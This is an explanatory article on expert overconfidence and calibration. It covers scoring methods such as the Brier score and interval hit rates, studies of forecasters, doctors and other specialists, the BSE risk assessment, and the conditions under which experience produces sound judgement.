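# Expert overconfidence and the limits of domain expertise when judging unfamiliar risks

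## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Overconfidence means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists have measured it mostly in students answering quiz questions. But expert overconfidence matters in practice because governments, courts and companies ask experts how likely some harm is and then act on the answer. The expert may have dealt with that harm many times, or it may be new, with no record of past cases to go on.

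A British case from the late 1980s belongs to the second sort. In April 1988 the government appointed a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, a zoologist, to advise on bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease that had recently appeared in cattle. By February 1989 officials had confirmed 2,888 cases, and no evidence linked the disease to any illness in people. According to the agriculture minister's statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1989), the official record of debates, the working party concluded that the risk to humans "appears remote". It pointed out that British sheep had carried scrapie, a related disease, for over 200 years with no sign of passing it to people. It also warned that the implications would be serious if its assessment proved wrong. A few paragraphs later, the minister himself called the risk "very remote".

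BSE did pass to people, as variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. The National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) counts 178 British deaths, 123 of them confirmed by examining the brain and 55 probable.

Nicholson reports in *BSE Inquiry out in the open*, a news article on the later public inquiry, that neither Southwood nor his three colleagues had active research experience of spongiform diseases. Even a lifelong scrapie researcher would have had no experience of BSE in humans, because nobody had ever seen a case. The 200 years of reassuring evidence concerned scrapie, a different disease in a different animal. An unfamiliar risk is a possible harm like this, with few or no past cases from which to estimate its frequency or learn by feedback. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, use BSE as an example of a hazard on which expert estimates deserve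 suspicion for that reason.

The death toll alone does not prove that the working party was overconfident, because events correctly described as "remote" sometimes happen. Judging whether it was overconfident requires a definition of an expert, a definition of overconfidence, and a way to score judgements against outcomes.

### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert is someone with recognised training, knowledge or experience in the field a question belongs to. Researchers usually identify experts by time on the task, scores on a knowledge test, or a job title or professional degree. These criteria do not select the same people. Southwood, for example, qualified by title but not by experience, because he was a distinguished scientist who was new to the disease in question.

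How researchers choose experts also affects how overconfident those experts appear. *Are experts overconfident?* (2023), a review across several disciplines, found that experts chosen for experience or title typically overrated their own judgements, while the findings for experts chosen by knowledge tests were mixed. This is plausibly because the tests select for accuracy, which long experience does not guarantee, and people who get most answers right have little room to overrate themselves.

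Some scholars set a stricter standard for expertise. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler cite the psychologist Anders Ericsson's requirement that experts be able to reproduce their superior performance, because a short run of good outcomes may be luck. Other definitions rely on reputation and confidence, which Larrick and Feiler consider inessential. They report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance. A study that recruits experts by reputation may therefore select for confident people before it measures their confidence.

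Even a sound criterion must fit the question. Wright and colleagues argue that the common belief that experts judge risks more accurately than the public rests on a single study with 15 experts. Those experts rated 30 hazards, including nuclear power, mountain climbing and spray cans, and probably no one has real expertise in all of them.

### Three things called overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) found that psychologists had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking one's performance is better than it is, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes he got five. Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others, as when a student is sure she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too certain.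 A builder is overprecise if he is "90% sure" of finishing each kitchen in five to six weeks but misses that window on half the jobs.

In one survey of empirical studies on overconfidence, about 64% dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement. The three don't rise and fall together, as they should if they had the same psychological cause, which researchers often assumed. People overestimate their scores on hard tasks but believe they did worse than others, and they underestimate their scores on easy tasks but believe they did better.

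Moore and Healy's explanation needs no vanity. A person who has just finished a quiz has a prior expectation of the score and a rough impression of how it went, and a sensible estimate lies between the two:

estimated score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × impression

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the impression gets less reliable. People know less about others' performance than about their own, so α is larger when they estimate others' scores. Suppose everyone expected scores of 5 out of 10, but the quiz was easy and everyone scored 9. With illustrative weights of 0.2 for oneself and 0.4 for others, a typical quiz taker estimates her own score at 8.2 and everyone else's at 7.4, so she underestimates her score but overplaces herself. If the quiz was hard and everyone scored 2, she estimates 2.6 for herself and 3.2 for the others, so she overestimates her score and underplaces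 herself.

Calling someone "overconfident" therefore means almost nothing unless we specify the sense. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three forms. Its size depends on how researchers ask the question, but Moore and Healy found that changing the question did not turn it into underprecision. Overprecision also bears most directly on a stated risk. The public has much more reason to care whether a toxicologist's "one in a million" should have been "one in a thousand" than whether she thinks herself better than her colleagues.

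### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 70% of the days for which she puts the chance of rain at 70%.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, describe how to draw a calibration curve:

1. Collect many probability judgements on questions whose answers the researcher knows or soon will.
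2. Sort the judgements into bands, putting everything from 0.60 to 0.69 together, for example.
3. Work out what proportion of the statements in each band were true.
4. Plot the average stated probability in each band against that proportion.

When judgments are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal of a calibration plot. In *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002) describe two simple forms of miscalibration: overprediction, where the stated probabilities are too high throughout, and underprediction, where they are too low throughout.

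Calibration curves are easy to misread when people are judging dangers. In many laboratory studies, participants choose between two answers (is absinthe a liqueur or a precious stone?) and give a probability between 50% and 100% that they are right. Overconfidence then appears as a curve below the diagonal, because fewer answers are correct than the stated probabilities imply. Risk estimates can range from 0 to 100%, and most are near the bottom. Someone who gives a 1% chance to harms that happen 10% of the time is overconfident, because they are 99% sure of safety and right only 90% of the time. Yet their curve is above the diagonal, which would usually suggest underconfidence. Overprecision about a rare danger often means estimating its probability too low.

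Badly chosen questions can also make people appear overconfident. For example, many people will be confidently wrong when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that good calibration becomes impossible if a test has only a few items and several are misleading in this way. Using many items is one protection.

Good calibration alone is not very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

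### Scoring a range

Many expert estimates are quantities, such as a failure rate, a death toll or a date. For these, researchers ask the expert for a range, commonly a 90% interval, which the expert thinks has a 5% chance of being too high to include the true value and a 5% chance of being too low. They then calculate the hit rate, the share of intervals that contain the true value. For a well-calibrated expert, it should be close to 90% over many questions.

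In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, people's 90% confidence intervals contained the correct answer less than half the time. Asking for wider intervals helps little. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an unpublished 1969 experiment in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard Business School students for intervals that should have missed the correct answer only 2% of the time, but the intervals missed it 46% of the time. Other students gave values they considered "astonishingly" low and high, and 38% of the correct answers fell outside that range.

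Ignorance of the facts does not fully explain this. In a 1973 study by Brown, also in that review, participants were given historical data for their forecasts. To forecast the consumer price index for the end of 1970, for example, they had every quarterly figure since 1962. Their 98% ranges still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had used the historical minimum and maximum as their limits.

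Hit rates are unreliable when based on only a few questions. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten 90% intervals will miss three or more about 7% of the time by chance, so seven hits out of ten is weak evidence of overconfidence. Five hits is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated person would do that badly or worse only about one time in 600. Hit rates are also easy to manipulate. Someone can give nine intervals from zero to a trillion and a tenth that is absurdly narrow, and get a hit rate of exactly 90% that contains no information.

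Overly narrow ranges do the most harm when an analysis combines them. Lichtenstein and colleagues discussed a criticism of the Rasmussen report, a $3 million study of nuclear power safety from the 1970s, which assumed 5% and 95% limits on failure rates at each level of the analysis. If those limits came from people's judgements and each range was too narrow, the errors would compound instead of cancelling.

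### The Brier score

Meteorologists wanted a single number that rewards calibration and discrimination together, and the one most forecasters still use is the score Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write down the stated probability as a decimal, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the figure for yes-or-no events.)

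Suppose a forecaster says 90% for each of 100 events, and 70 of them happen. The squared error is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the 70 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for each of the other 30. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, for an average of 0.25.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite the name a low value is good. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the proportion of events that happened in each group of identical forecasts, averaged over all the forecasts. Resolution measures discrimination. It is the squared gap between the proportion in each group and the overall proportion, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals c × (1 − c), where c is the overall proportion that happened. It is largest when c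 is one half.

The forecaster's reliability term is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Her resolution is zero because she gave the same forecast every time. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and 0.04 + 0.21 gives 0.25 again. The table compares her with three others who forecast the same 100 events.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
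| 70% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 50% for all | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 90% for 60 events (54 happen), 40% for the other 40 (16 happen) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Saying 70% throughout would have removed only the penalty for overconfidence. To score below 0.21, a forecaster has to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, as the one in the last row did. In the third row, the forecaster who is 90% sure and right 70% of the time gets the same score as someone who always says 50%. This row also illustrates a limitation that Lichtenstein and colleagues noted, which is that squaring removes the direction of the error. The score therefore does not show whether a forecaster was too confident or not confident enough, and one has to look at the curve to find out.

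The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities and zero. Suppose a type of accident happens once in 1,000 opportunities. A forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.001 on average, and one who always says 0.1% scores 0.000999, even though the difference between "never" and "one in a thousand" matters greatly to anyone deciding whether to build a containment wall. A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalises the first forecaster without limit if the accident happens.

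### What a single forecast can reveal

All these measures require many forecasts, but an unfamiliar risk usually provides only one. Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that a probability expresses a degree of belief, and there is no "correct" value in the world to compare it with. If someone gives a statement a probability of 0.7 and it turns out to be false, that alone does not invalidate the assessment. But if she gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with her assessments.

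A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. Otherwise, it can still shift trust between rival forecasters. If one scientist in 1989 had put the chance of BSE reaching humans at 1% and another had put it at 30%, the deaths that followed would favour the second forecast by 30 to 1. If BSE had never reached humans, the evidence would have favoured the first by only 99 to 70. So many years without an unlikely disaster are only weak evidence for the forecaster who called it very unlikely, unless each year was a separate test of the forecast.

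An analyst can also check a single forecast for coherence, meaning whether the expert's probabilities obey the rules of probability (for instance, the chances of all the possible outcomes must add up to 100%). Wright and colleagues say that coherence is the only thing an analyst can ensure when there is no outcome to compare the forecast with. But it is a poor substitute for calibration, since they found no relation in their own earlier experiments between how coherent people were and how well calibrated they were. Even a perfectly coherent person cannot automatically expect to be well calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A subjectivist view of calibration*, say that this expectation depends partly on whether she learns how earlier events turned out.

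Southwood's working party could not have learned that way, because there were no earlier events. The conclusion that reached Parliament also contained no number. If "remote" meant one in a hundred, the 178 deaths are strong evidence against the estimate, but they do not prove that the working party's four members were badly calibrated. Testing their calibration would require a few dozen other forecasts from the same four people, expressed as percentages.

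## How well calibrated specialists are within their own field

Few specialists leave a record of dozens of percentages that someone can check against events. Koehler and colleagues remarked in 2002 that relatively few studies had examined how experts judge probabilities in their natural environment. The results of those studies vary widely by profession. Weather forecasters are almost perfectly calibrated about rain, while doctors greatly overestimate the chance that a patient has pneumonia. Most of the specialists researchers have tested do badly when a question calls for a range instead of a yes or no.

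### Weather forecasters and bridge players

The US National Weather Service has routinely given the public a probability of rain since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Each forecast can be checked by the next day, so the service's archive is a very large test of calibration. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from everyday forecasts and experimental programmes, and concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. Plous's textbook, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, plots a later set of Murphy and Winkler's rain data, and the points lie almost exactly on the diagonal, where the forecast probability equals the observed frequency of rain.

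The temperature results are more surprising, because people usually do worst on quantities. Plous reports that in studies asking for 98% ranges, covering nearly 15,000 judgements, the true value fell outside the range 32% of the time. In Murphy and Winkler's *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), forecasters gave a range for the day's maximum or minimum temperature and the probability that it would fall inside that range. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded in the 1981 edition of their review that some data from weather forecasters suggest no overconfidence on this task either. They could not tell whether training, experience, special instructions or the subject itself explained this, though the next day's high may be easier to estimate within a range than a quantity such as a valve's failure rate.

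Gideon Keren's 1987 study of bridge players is the other standard example of good calibration. In contract bridge, an auction commits one player, the declarer, to winning at least a certain number of tricks before play begins. Keren's players estimated the probability that the declarer would succeed. Plous counts expert bridge players, weather forecasters and professional oddsmakers among the few groups that show little or no overconfidence, and notes that all of them get regular feedback on their judgements.

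Playing bridge does not by itself make people well calibrated. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated Keren's task with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 forecasts. Contracts that the amateurs considered impossible or very unlikely succeeded about 40% of the time, and contracts that they considered certain or almost certain succeeded only about 75% of the time. Their forecasts carried some information but were far too extreme at both ends. Declarers gave much the same forecasts as the opponents trying to defeat them, although controlling the play might be expected to make declarers more confident.

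Tying prizes to accuracy didn't improve the forecasts. At some of the tournaments, three randomly chosen players each won 100 złoty (about €23) whatever they had forecast. At the others, the three winners received up to 200 złoty depending on their Brier scores. Three small prizes per tournament are a weak incentive, so larger prizes might still make a difference, but the result makes carelessness a less likely explanation.

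Bridge players who are well calibrated on one question about their game may not be on another. In *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013), competitive players predicted their own results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. Their predictions were overconfident, even though they knew how their skill compared with other players' and remembered their past results without bias.

### Doctors and clinical psychologists

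Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, a reprint of a 1981 study, examined physicians at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability that a patient had the disease, and most of their points on Plous's graph fall below the diagonal. But they used their medical knowledge sensibly. They responded to differences in how much each symptom revealed, and they appeared to make correct use of the base rate, which is how common pneumonia is among such patients.

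The size of the error is harder to establish. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage*, a blog post, cites an unnamed study in which doctors were on average 88% confident that their patients had pneumonia and only 20% of those patients had it. A survey of outpatient clinics in eight US states, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), is easier to check. It put four written scenarios to doctors and other practitioners, and 553 of them answered every question. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, a trade-press report, gives the estimates from attending physicians, who have finished their training:

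| Scenario | Physicians' estimate | Estimate the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

Attending physicians' estimates came closer to published disease rates than those of nurse practitioners and doctors still in training, so experience seems to have helped somewhat. However, the estimates were not compared with what happened to real patients.

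A doctor who puts the chance of pneumonia at 95% when the evidence supports about 55% is too certain, which is overprecision. A doctor who says 50% after a negative X-ray is not certain enough, because she could be more than 80% sure that the patient does not have pneumonia. Both overestimate the chance of disease. Doctors may do this because missing a case is usually worse than treating a healthy patient, but that is a reason to treat at a lower probability, not to raise the estimate.

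Extra information about a case can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. In a 1965 experiment that Plous describes, Stuart Oskamp gave 8 clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and 6 undergraduates a case history of a 29-year-old man, Joseph Kidd, in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same five-option multiple-choice questions about him and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. After the first, they averaged 33% confidence and 26% accuracy, where guessing would have given 20%. As they read about Kidd's childhood, education and time in the army, their confidence rose, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. By the end, more than 90% were overconfident.

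Oskamp found no significant differences between the ratings of the psychologists, the graduate students and the undergraduates. The study included only eight psychologists, so this is weak evidence that clinical training makes no difference. The rise in confidence is more informative, because it appeared when the same people answered the same questions with more material.

### What knowledge does to a range

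Research before 2008 gave little support to the idea that specialists' greater knowledge makes their 90% ranges contain the truth more often than other people's. In one study, advertising, petroleum and money-management professionals gave 90% and 95% ranges about their own industries, and the ranges typically contained the truth 40–60% of the time. That study had no novices for comparison. Another study asked experts and well-informed amateurs to forecast foreign exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The experts' single best guesses tended to be better, but both groups' 90% ranges contained the actual rate between 40% and 56% of the time.

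Auditors did much better in a third study. Their 98% ranges for account balances contained the true figure 93% of the time. However, they had received detailed training in probability and chances to revise their answers, so auditing expertise may not explain the result.

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008) reviews these studies and reports a more direct comparison. In 2002, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv gave the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Twenty questions were about UCSD, such as what percentage of its students came from San Diego. The other 20 were about the IT industry, such as how many personal computers manufacturers had shipped worldwide in 2001. Each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other. This made it possible to distinguish an effect of expertise,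 which would make each group do better on its own subject, from differences in age or caution, which would show up on both halves.

Participants gave a 90% range for each question. The instructions told the students to expect about four misses in 40 and said no question was meant to be tricky. Half the questions asked for percentages and half for quantities.

McKenzie and colleagues measured three things about each range: whether it contained the true value, how wide it was, and how far its midpoint was from the truth. They called the last of these the error. A range contains the truth only if

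error ≤ width ÷ 2

so a person can improve her hit rate either by aiming better or by widening her range. Someone who aims better and narrows her range in the same proportion gains nothing. The true share of UCSD students from San Diego was 24%. Imagine that an IT professional answers 30–60%. His midpoint is 45%, so his error is 21 points, which is more than half the width of his range (15 points), and he misses. A student who answers 26–36% has a midpoint of 31% and an error of only 7 points. But half the width of her range is 5 points, so she misses too. She knows three times as much by this measure, and is just as overconfident.

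Something close to this happened with the percentage questions. The results for both kinds of question were:

| Questions | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' midpoints | Experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Closer to the truth | Narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Closer to the truth | No reliable difference |

The difference in hit rates was small and not statistically significant for percentages, but it was significant for quantities, mainly because the students did badly on the IT questions. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the students struggled because the numbers were so large. The true answers to the IT quantity questions averaged over 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the UCSD questions, and it is hard to give a wide enough range with little idea of the right magnitude. They regard the quantity result as an exception and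 expect experts and novices to have similar hit rates in general. That is a guess, and the data also fit a small real advantage for experts. Even so, the experts' hit rate of 43% or 44% was less than half of the 90% the participants claimed.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people who know more give narrower ranges, even though wider ones would be right more often, because they want their answers to be informative. Suppose one person guesses that a house will sell for $480,000–$520,000 and another guesses $200,000–$800,000. If it sells for $525,000, only the second person is right, but many people would prefer the first answer because the second is too wide to help them decide on a bid. Listeners can also see at once whether a range is narrow, but they need many outcomes to find out whether the person giving it is well calibrated. Experts therefore have a strong incentive to give the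 narrow ranges their audience wants.

A forecast range that is too narrow can be expensive when someone plans around its limits. McKenzie and colleagues mention a leading US manufacturer that set a new factory's capacity using the sales range its marketing staff had projected. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand.

Most people seem to overestimate how well calibrated experts are. In a second experiment, 136 other UCSD students read the percentage questions and predicted how the experts and novices had done. They correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with midpoints closer to the truth. They predicted that novices' ranges would contain the truth 48% of the time, close to the actual 41%, but they predicted about 75% for experts, when the actual figure was 44%. They made the same mistake about UCSD students answering questions about UCSD, which suggests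 that experts overrate their own calibration too.

The experts in McKenzie and colleagues' study knew their subject but had not practiced making estimates about it. An undergraduate can know a lot about her university without ever having estimated how many of its freshmen live off campus. The study therefore shows how subject knowledge affects the ranges people give, but not how years of making and checking estimates would affect them. The currency experts, however, were making the kind of forecasts they made at work, and their hit rates were about as poor.

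### Five thousand ranges from working experts

A much larger body of evidence comes from studies that consulted experts for practical purposes. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 17 years of such studies by Delft University of Technology and others, including work on how material disperses through the atmosphere and settles. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analyses roughly five thousand 90% ranges from this collection for which researchers now know the true values.

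Overconfidence has been found to differ significantly between studies, between experts and between questions within the same study. We can therefore learn little about any particular panel from a single figure for expert overconfidence.

Lin and Bier concluded that much of the apparent difference between questions may be random variation in the outcomes. When most of a panel misses on one question, the question may have been unusually hard, or the outcome may have been a fluke. Lin and Bier could begin to separate these explanations because some questions had several outcomes. For example, experts might give a range for the concentration of a gas one kilometre from its release, and engineers might then repeat the release five times. If the range contains three of the results and misses two, only the outcome changed, because the question was equally difficult each time.

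If some members of a panel are reliably better calibrated than others, whoever combines their answers should give those members more weight, as Cooke's method does. Lin and Bier thought their results supported this. Lin's paper with Wang, *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, was less encouraging. It compared how far off experts expected to be with how far off they were, because scoring each range as a hit or a miss is unstable when an expert answers only a few questions. On this measure, the variation between experts was smaller than both the variation between questions and the chance variation in outcomes. Lin and Wang concluded that screening experts with seed questions (questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know) may have limited benefit.

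Both findings can be true, because a difference between experts can be statistically significant in a large data set and still be small compared with everything else that affects the results.

Even physicists underestimate the errors in their own measurements. A physicist who measures a constant publishes an error bar with it, a margin within which the true value probably lies. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared published error bars with better values from later measurements and found that the bars had been too short. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by roughly four times his stated margin. Repeating a measurement reveals its random scatter, but not a fault in the apparatus that shifts every reading the same way. Physicists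 have to judge how large such faults might be, and that judgement can be overprecise.

### Experts and the three forms of overconfidence

Ranges and error bars test only for overprecision. The 2023 review *Are experts overconfident?* also covered overestimation and overplacement, and found a different pattern for each. Experts were overprecise whether researchers had chosen them for experience, knowledge or title. The reviewers doubt that expertise has much to do with this, because overprecision is so common among people generally. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' finding that experts' and novices' ranges miss the true value about equally often.

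Overestimation was also typical, except among experts chosen by knowledge tests, for whom the findings were mixed.

In the few studies of overplacement, which mostly define experts by knowledge, experts by contrast tended to underplace themselves, believing they were less far above others than they were. Moore and Healy's formula can produce this result even if experts are not modest. Using the same illustrative weights as before, suppose everyone expects scores of 5 out of 10, and an expert then scores 9 while everyone else scores 5. She estimates her own score at 8.2. Because she found the test easy, she assumes others did too and puts their scores at 7.4. She therefore thinks she is 0.8 points ahead when she is 4 points ahead.

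A specialist can underestimate how she compares with her colleagues and still put far too narrow a range around her estimates, so a modest manner is not evidence of good calibration.

The reviewers also covered economic research, which sometimes infers overconfidence from unwise behaviour or inaccurate predictions. Experts appear overconfident by that standard too, but this evidence is weaker than a calibration curve because an executive who makes a bad acquisition may have been badly paid, badly advised or unlucky.

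### Were the questions fair?

The most serious objection to this research came in the early 1990s, when the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that much of the overconfidence seen in the laboratory came from how researchers picked their questions. People judge unfamiliar facts by clues that usually work. For example, a capital is often the largest city in its country, so someone who relies on that clue will usually be right and can reasonably feel confident. But a researcher who wants an interesting quiz will ask about exceptions, such as whether Canberra is bigger than Sydney. On a test full of such questions, sensible people look overconfident, even though their confidence matches how often the clue works in ordinary life.

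Gigerenzer and his colleagues drew German cities at random and asked people which of two was larger. People were not overconfident on these questions, though the same people were overconfident on an ordinary set of general-knowledge questions.

Overconfidence also depends on how difficult the questions are. In an experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff that Plous describes, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, but their average confidence was 68%. When the same researchers asked people to predict whether 12 stocks would rise or fall, accuracy was 47% and confidence 65%. Overconfidence shrank on easier questions, and once people were right more than 80% of the time, they often became underconfident. Part of this pattern comes from the answer scale, which starts at 50% when there are two options. Someone who is guessing can't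 report confidence below 50%, so any error in her confidence counts as overconfidence.

Plous replies that later studies also found overconfidence in everyday judgements. In more than 10,000 predictions about their own and other people's behaviour, participants were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. This answers the complaint that the early questions were trivial or obscure, but it doesn't fully answer Gigerenzer's objection, because a researcher can choose an unrepresentative set of everyday questions as easily as an unrepresentative set of cities.

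The objection about misleading questions is strong against quizzes with two options but much weaker against the evidence on specialists. The physicians' patients were the people who came to the clinic, not cases picked to mislead. Currency experts were asked for the exchange rate a week ahead, which is not a trick question, and their ranges missed it about half the time when they should have missed it one time in ten. The experts in the Delft collection were answering questions that somebody needed answered. McKenzie and colleagues list studies in which people's ranges contained the truth far too seldom, typically 30% to 60% of the time, and the list includes a 1999 study by Juslin and two co-authors. Careful selection of questions can remove most of the overconfidence from a choice between two answers, but a large part of it remains when people have to give a range.

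McKenzie and colleagues' own 40 questions are more open to criticism, because there is no evidence that the team chose them at random from all possible questions about UCSD and the IT industry. An unrepresentative set could have lowered everyone's hit rate, but it would not easily explain why experts' ranges were narrower and centred closer to the correct answers.

The difficulty of a question doesn't excuse overconfidence about risk. If specialists are well calibrated on typical questions in their field and overconfident on hard ones, a government can trust their routine estimates. But whether a new cattle disease will infect people is a hard question, and the clues that usually work, such as two centuries of scrapie in sheep with no known harm to people, are the ones most likely to mislead.

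## When experience produces sound judgement

Gary Klein spent much of his career studying fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgements were often right, while Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgement, starting with his own. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost no help in predicting performance there, but he remained just as confident when he assessed new candidates.

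The psychologists Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that experience produces trustworthy intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback.

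Both conditions follow from their account of intuition, which they took from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon. Intuition, in this account, is just recognition. A person notices something in the situation that matches a pattern in memory, and recalls the answer that goes with it. There is no pattern to learn unless some sign reliably accompanies the outcome, and she can learn it only by seeing enough cases and finding out how they ended. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets win more often over time, so she can learn to recognise them.

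### A nurse and a stock picker

Nursing in a neonatal intensive care unit meets both conditions. In a 1993 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could spot life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but when the interviewers took them through particular cases, they described a set of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in infected adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training programme.

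An infection changes how a baby looks and behaves early on, so nurses have signs to recognise. A nurse sees many babies and soon learns from a blood test whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein do not report how often the nurses raised false alarms, so the study is better evidence that the signs exist than that the nurses were well calibrated.

Stock prices are not regular enough for experience to produce sound judgement. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Stock pickers get plenty of practice and see the results every day, but they can learn almost nothing from it. Some will still succeed by chance. If 1,000 people picked stocks by tossing coins, and each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it five years running. Their records would look like skill, and Kahneman and Klein warn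 that lucky people like this become overconfident.

A person can be an expert at one task and not at a closely related one. Larrick and Feiler point out that a financial analyst can estimate what a company's shares should be worth, because earnings and market conditions are good guides to their value, but can't reliably predict how the price will change. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule in most professions. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail.

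Even in a regular environment, experts can meet a kind of case they have had no chance to learn about. Klein's fire commanders usually considered only one plan. They recognised the type of fire, thought of a plausible response, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. This worked because they could draw on more than a decade of fires. But if a skyscraper is burning and something has damaged the heat shielding on its supports, a commander may have no similar fire to remember.

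### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Experience can also make judgement worse. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them did develop typhoid because he had infected them, so his own records would have made him look like an excellent diagnostician.

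The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments like this "wicked". Milder versions occur in ordinary work. Larrick and Feiler mention managers who learn how the people they hired turned out but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Suppose a manager hires only graduates of famous universities and 80% of them do well. She may conclude that the degree is a good sign, but it doesn't help her predict performance if 80% of the rejected applicants would have done well too.

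People cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from real skill or a misleading pattern, because both kinds arrive quickly and feel right. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so a few weak facts that agree can produce a very confident judgement. They therefore recommend ignoring the expert's confidence and examining the environment and the expert's opportunities to learn it.

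### Shanteau's list

The psychologist James Shanteau had reached similar conclusions earlier. Researchers disagreed about experts, according to Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, largely because they had studied different professions. Decision researchers had mostly looked at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found them poor. Cognitive scientists had mostly looked at fields such as physics and found experts impressive. Shanteau compared the tasks themselves and listed the features that went with good and poor performance:

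| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge human behaviour |
| They agree about what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
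| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can break the problem into parts | They cannot break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

His good performers included livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts. The poor performers included stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some tasks and poorly at others.

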